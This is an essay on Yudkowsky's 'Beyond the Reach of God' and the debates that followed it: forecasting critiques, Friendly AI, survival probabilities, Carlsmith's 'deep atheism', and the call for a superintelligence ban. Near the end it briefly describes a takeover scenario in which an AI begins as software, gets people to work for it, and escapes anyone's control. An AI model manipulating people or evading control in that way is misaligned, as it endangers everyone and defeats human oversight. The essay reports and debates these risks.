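Yudkowsky later argued for large probabilities, and he now regards it as nearly certain that AI will kill everyone. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel argues that people should give his estimates no more weight than those of any other smart person who has thought about AI risk for a long time. His reason is that Yudkowsky has repeatedly made dramatic forecasts with too much confidence. Two examples he considers fairly clear-cut are the early forecast about nanotechnology and one from 2001, when Yudkowsky expected his small team to develop an AI that would "reach transhumanity" between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

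A more disputed example comes from a debate that Yudkowsky held with Hanson in 2008, the year of the essay. Yudkowsky imagined a small team acquiring some deep insights, going down into a basement and writing an AI that could reprogram itself and soon transform the world. Garfinkel looked for the positive arguments and lists four that stood out:

- A person's genetic information fits into less than a gigabyte.
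- The brain does not look very complicated next to a computer operating system.
- A small difference in architecture seems to separate humans from chimpanzees, who cannot compete with us in any science.
- Natural selection is a simple procedure, and it produced the human mind.

Garfinkel thinks these fall far short of the sudden rise in economic output, by more than a dozen orders of magnitude, that the forecast required. He also notes that AI has since advanced by using huge amounts of computing power and data, which Hanson had accused Yudkowsky of underrating.

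None of this affects the essay's claim about what is possible, which would be just as sound if a hopeless forecaster had made it. But it does suggest that a person can stop being certain of a good future and become certain of disaster instead. One can also apply Yudkowsky's test in reverse. Before calling a disaster inevitable, one should name what would prevent a good outcome and imagine a lawful universe in which things go well.

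Garfinkel had said that he cherry-picked his examples, and after a long discussion he published corrections. He now thought that his post's central claim, about how far to defer to Yudkowsky, was "importantly under-supported". He said he should have explained that he found the examples by reading old papers and mailing lists. He would also narrow his criticism of the forecasts of sudden AI progress, and qualify or drop an example about "coherence arguments", which use theorems about rational choice to predict how advanced AI will behave. He stood by his charge that Yudkowsky had shown a "substantial bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions".

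Oliver Habryka replied that the two clear-cut examples date from when Yudkowsky was barely out of his teens, and that he has disowned his views from that period many times. Habryka added that the dates in the 2001 text were given only as a guess. He also argued that Yudkowsky still believes the arguments in the disputed examples, so it is unfair to blame him for not admitting they were mistakes. Garfinkel only partly accepted the point about age. He replied that many young people hold silly opinions, but very few found an organisation and spend years of their career on the belief that a new technology will soon kill everyone.

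Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thought that Garfinkel was measuring the wrong thing. He argued that in a new field a mixed record is "the price of entry", and that people who never say anything bold have no record to criticise. He would correct Yudkowsky's numbers for overconfidence but still take the general direction of his views very seriously. This seems right as advice about which dangers to investigate, but it helps less in deciding whether the risk is 5% or 99%, which was Garfinkel's concern.

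Gwern, who had also commented on the essay in 2008, pointed out that far more researchers take the danger seriously now than in the 1990s, when Yudkowsky was almost alone. Garfinkel replied by imagining a forecaster who in 2020 gave a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. Russia's invasion of Ukraine then leads most people to raise their estimates, but the estimates remain much closer to 0% than 50%. The forecaster was early and may have noticed something others missed, but 50% was probably still too high.

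Yudkowsky did not have time to review Garfinkel's post before it appeared. A commenter quoted an older passage in which Yudkowsky makes fun of "a certain teenaged futurist" who in 1999 had expected self-improving AI in 2020 and nanotechnological war before 2015. Another commenter defended the 2020 date, arguing that almost everyone else in 1999 would have dismissed the idea and was further from the truth.

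Commenters also disputed whether the failure of a doomsday forecast counts against the forecaster. One argued that it doesn't, because if the forecast had come true, nobody would be left to notice. Another replied with a story in which terrorists have tied you up with your friend Eli, who is 99% sure that a device across the room is a bomb with an even chance of exploding every minute. Twelve hours later, you are both still alive. By the same arithmetic as before, seven minutes without an explosion would lower Eli's 99% to about 44%. The first commenter conceded the point, but remained uneasy that somebody who predicts extinction can never collect on a bet that it will happen.

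## What did Yudkowsky and his readers think should follow?

Yudkowsky thought most people needed to do very little about this. Near the end of *Beyond the Reach of God*, he tells readers who value happiness above everything else to think about how unprotected they are just long enough to take precautions. They should wear a seat belt, get health insurance, perhaps donate now and then to an organisation that works on existential risk, and sign up for cryonics (preserving a body at very low temperature in the hope that later medicine can revive it). After that they may as well stop, because dwelling on the fragility of life won't make them happier.

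For some people no precaution would have worked. Yudkowsky's example is a twelfth-century peasant, who could not have escaped annihilation even if she had understood her situation perfectly. Problems arise whether or not anyone can solve them. This is part of what he means by neutrality, and he says it applies to planets as much as to people. One reader answered that the peasant did do something, because she passed on a religious tradition that eventually inspired him to hope that engineers could one day reach back and save her. He admitted that this might prove impossible, and in any case she could hardly have counted on it.

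Cryonics is the odd item on the list. A commenter asked how anyone in an unprotected universe could know that the first civilisation able to revive them wouldn't be a theocracy that tortured them for a thousand years. The reply was that it's a gamble and Yudkowsky thinks the odds are good. Another commenter worked out what the odds would have to be. Write *H* for the value of a good revival, *O* for oblivion and *T* for torture. Ignoring the fee, signing up is worthwhile if

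P(good revival) × (*H* − *O*) > P(torture) × (*O* − *T*)

Suppose the drop from oblivion to torture is a hundred times as large as the rise from oblivion to a good revival. Then a good revival has to be more than a hundred times as likely as torture. The commenter thought the true ratio could be anything from tiny to huge, and the essay doesn't estimate it.

Some readers wanted to do more than take precautions. One imagined people reading the essay, agreeing that nobody else would save them, and going back to their boring programming jobs the next morning. He asked what they should do besides give money to the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky had little to suggest, and replied that nonprofits doing skilled work find it extraordinarily hard to use volunteers.

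### A problem that allows no second attempt

Yudkowsky makes an exception for anyone who plans to take on an "uncalibrated challenge of instant death", above all people who want to build a superintelligence. He says they must not avoid thinking about neutrality.

Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligence because he hoped it could protect people. Nobody can change the laws of physics, but people might arrange matter within their future light cone, the region that a signal sent from here and now could reach, so that something checks for catastrophes and prevents them. Children there might still burn a finger, but cars would never run them over. A superintelligence could protect adults too, since it would not be intimidated by problems where one failure means death.

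But no such mind exists, and a mistake in building one could kill everyone, so humanity would have to get through at least one lethal problem without its help. Yudkowsky writes that "building an adult is itself an adult challenge". He closes by asking what rules a child should follow to solve an adult problem.

In the comments, Yudkowsky said he hoped to build a very powerful optimisation process that was not a person, had no experiences and placed no value on itself. It would guard people while they matured, without deciding for them what humanity's adulthood should be like. He called it an emergency measure that should do as little as possible but everything necessary. One reader objected that even this would make redundant everybody who tries to act like an adult, including cancer researchers and relief workers. His mention of burnt fingers suggests that he would leave people some real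 responsibilities, but he doesn't say how many, and the threshold is open to argument, as it is in the God-universe.

Yudkowsky spent the following days on his closing question. *On Doing the Impossible*, from 6 October, distinguishes two uses of the word "impossible". A mathematician can prove that something is impossible given certain axioms, but people mostly mean that they can't see a way to do it. That impression may fade after a year or two of study. Yudkowsky recommends persistence, but he also tells most people to stick to the possible, because exceptional talent only qualifies someone to try and the attempt risks years of their life.

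*Make an Extraordinary Effort*, published the next day, warns that trying harder in familiar ways may not be enough. A desperate person can lift more than usual, but to lift a truck they need a different method. Unusual methods are also more dangerous, and might blow up the truck and some bystanders. A commenter pointed out that using dangerous methods seems to conflict with getting Friendly AI right the first time. Another replied that if one slip with a sword would take off your leg, you should practise with a foam sword until you are a master. This is sensible if the practice resembles the real thing, but nobody knows how well experience with weak AI systems would prepare people to build a superintelligence.

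The most direct answer is in *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, from 8 October. Yudkowsky argues that people who set out to try can succeed at trying and leave the problem unsolved, so they must intend to solve it. They must also keep in view every reason why they can't, or they will seize on a false solution. He doesn't ask them to believe they will win, and he warns against working hard believing that the universe is fair enough to reward it. "But you can lose," he writes. "It's allowed to happen." He ends by saying that adult problems only begin to come into sight at this level of effort.

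These rules could stop someone from giving up too early or settling for a bad plan. But they don't explain how to make an AI safe, and a person could follow all of them and still fail. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he could fail too, and said he did not know how to estimate his chance of building a Friendly AI.

### Is Friendly AI a replacement for God?

Caledonian, a regular critic on the blog, dismissed Friendly AI as a reaction to Yudkowsky's departure from Judaism. He said that no "magical sky daddy" was coming, and that trying to make reality a safe and cosy haven would only cause harm. Another reader replied that they had once taken in an abandoned kitten, fed it and found it a home, and asked whether that had harmed the kitten. They added that people looking for new antibiotics are also trying to make reality safer.

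Yudkowsky points out that a Friendly AI would resemble God. Just after explaining that God doesn't fetch lemonade, he remarks that a Friendly AI might not grant every request either. But in the God-universe, protection already exists, whatever anybody does. A Friendly AI protects no one until somebody builds it, and the builders may get it wrong or never finish, so people can work toward it but can't count on it.

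Caledonian might be right about the motive, but that wouldn't show that a substitute for God can't be built. It would be a reason to check the plan carefully, since someone who misses God may overestimate the chance of building one. Yudkowsky made a similar mistake in the 1990s, when he trusted a superintelligence to be moral on its own.

Another commenter objected that the essay moved from "there is no protection" to "let's despair". Babies cry because crying brings adults, he wrote, but we are the only adults here, so despair achieves nothing and we should ask what we can do to make things better. Somebody asked whether this made all emotions pointless. A third reader replied that despair does have an effect, since it stops people from acting.

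This reading of the essay is unfair, because Yudkowsky included his hopeful passage to avoid causing needless despair. But the effect on readers varied. Several said their mood hadn't changed, and one felt great relief that somebody else saw the world the same way. A graduate student reported "sheer existential terror" and asked which skills were worth learning if machines might soon do the work. Telling this reader that terror is useless would probably not have helped much. Yudkowsky opens by advising people who want to keep their biases for the sake of happiness to consider not reading on, which seems right for some readers.

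### How much safety is possible?

Yudkowsky's guardrails would be less attractive if they could only postpone humanity's end. Humanity can last for ever only if the risks from each century add up to a finite total, so it matters how fast they fall. The table compares three cases, where *n* is the number of the century.

| Risk in century *n* | Chance of surviving 100 centuries | 10,000 centuries | For ever |
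| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1%, constant | 37% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 1/(2*n*): 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 … | 5.6% | 0.56% | 0 |
| 1/(*n* + 1)²: 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 … | 50.5% | just over 50% | 50% |

In the second row the risk keeps falling, but too slowly, and survival still becomes hopeless. In the third row, each factor 1 − 1/*k*² equals (*k* − 1)(*k* + 1)/*k*², so almost everything cancels when the factors are multiplied:

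(1·3)/(2·2) × (2·4)/(3·3) × (3·5)/(4·4) × … = (*N* + 2) / (2(*N* + 1)) after *N* centuries

This gets closer and closer to one half.

The total matters because, for any risk *r*, 1 − *r* is never more than e^(−*r*). The chance of survival is therefore at most e raised to minus the sum of the risks, and it goes to zero if the sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, then after some century all the remaining risks add up to less than a half. Anyone who gets that far has a better than even chance of lasting for ever. (This assumes that no single century has a risk of 100%.)

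Commenters disagreed about whether real risks could fall like this. One said that people would have to keep inventing new kinds of protection forever, which he compared to making an extra Horcrux every day (in the Harry Potter books, a Horcrux keeps its maker from dying). He thought that even then there would be some fixed chance that all the backups fail at once, or that empty space collapses into a different state and destroys everything. Another agreed that the speed of light and the laws of thermodynamics seem to rule out permanent safety, but wouldn't put its chance at zero, because unknown physics might allow it.

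Even a constant risk of extinction can be small enough for humanity to last a very long time. At one in a billion per century, humanity would have a 99% chance of lasting another billion years. The pessimists may well be right that it can't last "for ever", but Yudkowsky had promised only a future that might be "fair(er)", and for that purpose a very low risk is nearly as good as one that vanishes.

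### Carlsmith's deep atheism

In "Deep atheism and AI risk" (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the outlook behind Yudkowsky's writing. He calls simple disbelief in God "shallow atheism". A deep atheist also stops trusting other things that people rely on as they would on a parent. For Yudkowsky, these include nature and, more surprisingly, intelligence.

If a perfect God made everything, then whatever exists must be good at some level, even if nobody can see how. Without God, the fact that something exists is no evidence that it is good. Carlsmith imagines shaking a box of sand and guessing whether the result is good. If only a sandcastle counts as good, the result almost certainly isn't. Yudkowsky's idea of a good future is about as specific as a sandcastle, so he expects a future that nobody steers to contain almost nothing of value. Someone who wanted only an absence of suffering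 would start out more hopeful, since most arrangements of sand contain no suffering. Carlsmith stresses that these are only starting points, and that evidence can quickly outweigh them.

Yudkowsky distrusts bare intelligence because it can work out how to reach a goal but can't supply the goal. Some philosophers disagree because they think moral truths exist independently of nature and reason gives us access to them. Carlsmith points out that they should then expect sufficiently clever AIs to agree with us about morality, just as the AIs would about mathematics. Few of these philosophers are willing to rely on that agreement. Some say the AI would know what is good but might not care, which is what Bostrom told Yudkowsky in 1998.

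Carlsmith disagrees with Yudkowsky about how much distrust follows. He accepts that an honest inquirer can't rule out a possibility because it would be too horrible. But how far to trust a particular parent, government or scientific institution is, he thinks, a separate question that depends on evidence. A person could conclude without any wishful thinking that things will almost certainly be fine. Carlsmith doesn't conclude this himself, but he thinks Yudkowsky often treats such disagreements about evidence as failures of honesty.

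Carlsmith also takes up a point from the writer Kaj Sotala, that vigilance uses up resources and the mere possibility of danger doesn't justify using them. On this view, before checking everything yourself, you should ask how likely the danger is and whether you would do better than the people you are checking. He writes, "But sometimes the rational should stay as children." This fits Yudkowsky's advice to buckle the seat belt and leave it there, but is harder to reconcile with Yudkowsky's suspicion of almost everyone else's competence.

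Carlsmith does admire the honesty. He remembers going, just after Donald Trump's election in 2016, to his first winter solstice gathering with the rationalists, the community that grew up around LessWrong. The speakers said that things might not be OK and that nobody knew, and he was grateful that they offered no comfort without evidence for it. The essay has been part of this tradition. A version abridged for reading aloud appeared on LessWrong in December 2011, and posts about a 2012 ritual called "A Moment of Darkness" and about Boston's 2018 solstice link to the original.

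### From building it to banning it

In 2008 Yudkowsky expected a small, privately funded team to build Friendly AI. He explains in *Make an Extraordinary Effort* that he would be a fool to make a plan that needed even 10% of people to think or act outside their comfort zone.

By April 2022 he had lost hope in the effort. In a LessWrong post published on April Fools' Day, which many readers took seriously, he wrote that humanity was not going to solve the problem and should try to die with slightly more dignity. He measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, so every doubling of the odds counts equally. Going from one chance in a thousand to about two in a thousand is worth as much as going from 50% to 67%. In 2008 he had told people they must set out to win, but this measure gives them a reason to keep working even when they don't expect to.

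In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that nobody understands how today's AIs work internally or knows how to get them to do what we want, and they call for an international treaty to stop all work that could produce superintelligence. Soares told The Spectator, in *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence*, that states should enforce the treaty by bombing data centres as a last resort, even those of a rogue state with nuclear weapons.

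Yudkowsky still thinks that a single failure would be fatal, but he no longer wants anyone to try with present knowledge. His new plan also needs broad cooperation, which his old one was designed to do without. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who agrees with much of what the pair want, told The Spectator that stopping work now was "not going to happen". He put the chance that AI kills everyone at 2% or higher, and said one must weigh this against how AI could help with disease, climate change and the threat of nuclear war. The roboticist Rodney Brooks called the book's scenario "crap", and thought people would have time to stop a malevolent AI because robots take so long to deploy. But the AI in the scenario begins as software and gets people to work for it, so the slow deployment of robots is only limited comfort.

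A treaty would guarantee nothing either. If there were a 1% chance each year that somebody secretly built a lethal superintelligence, the ban would be more likely than not to fail within 70 years. It would give people time, which they would have to use to reduce the risk further.

The idea of slowing down has since gained support among AI companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Three Labs With a Plan and A Memorandum*, a post that links to Yudkowsky's essay, describes an OpenAI plan that calls for international coordination so that the main developers could slow AI down for safety. Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already called for the same thing. Such a slowdown is much less than a ban, and OpenAI still intended to let AI improve itself. Mowshowitz complains that the company wrote of "catastrophic" risks but never of extinction, and that it worried about the wrong people controlling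 AI but did not take seriously the possibility that nobody would control it.
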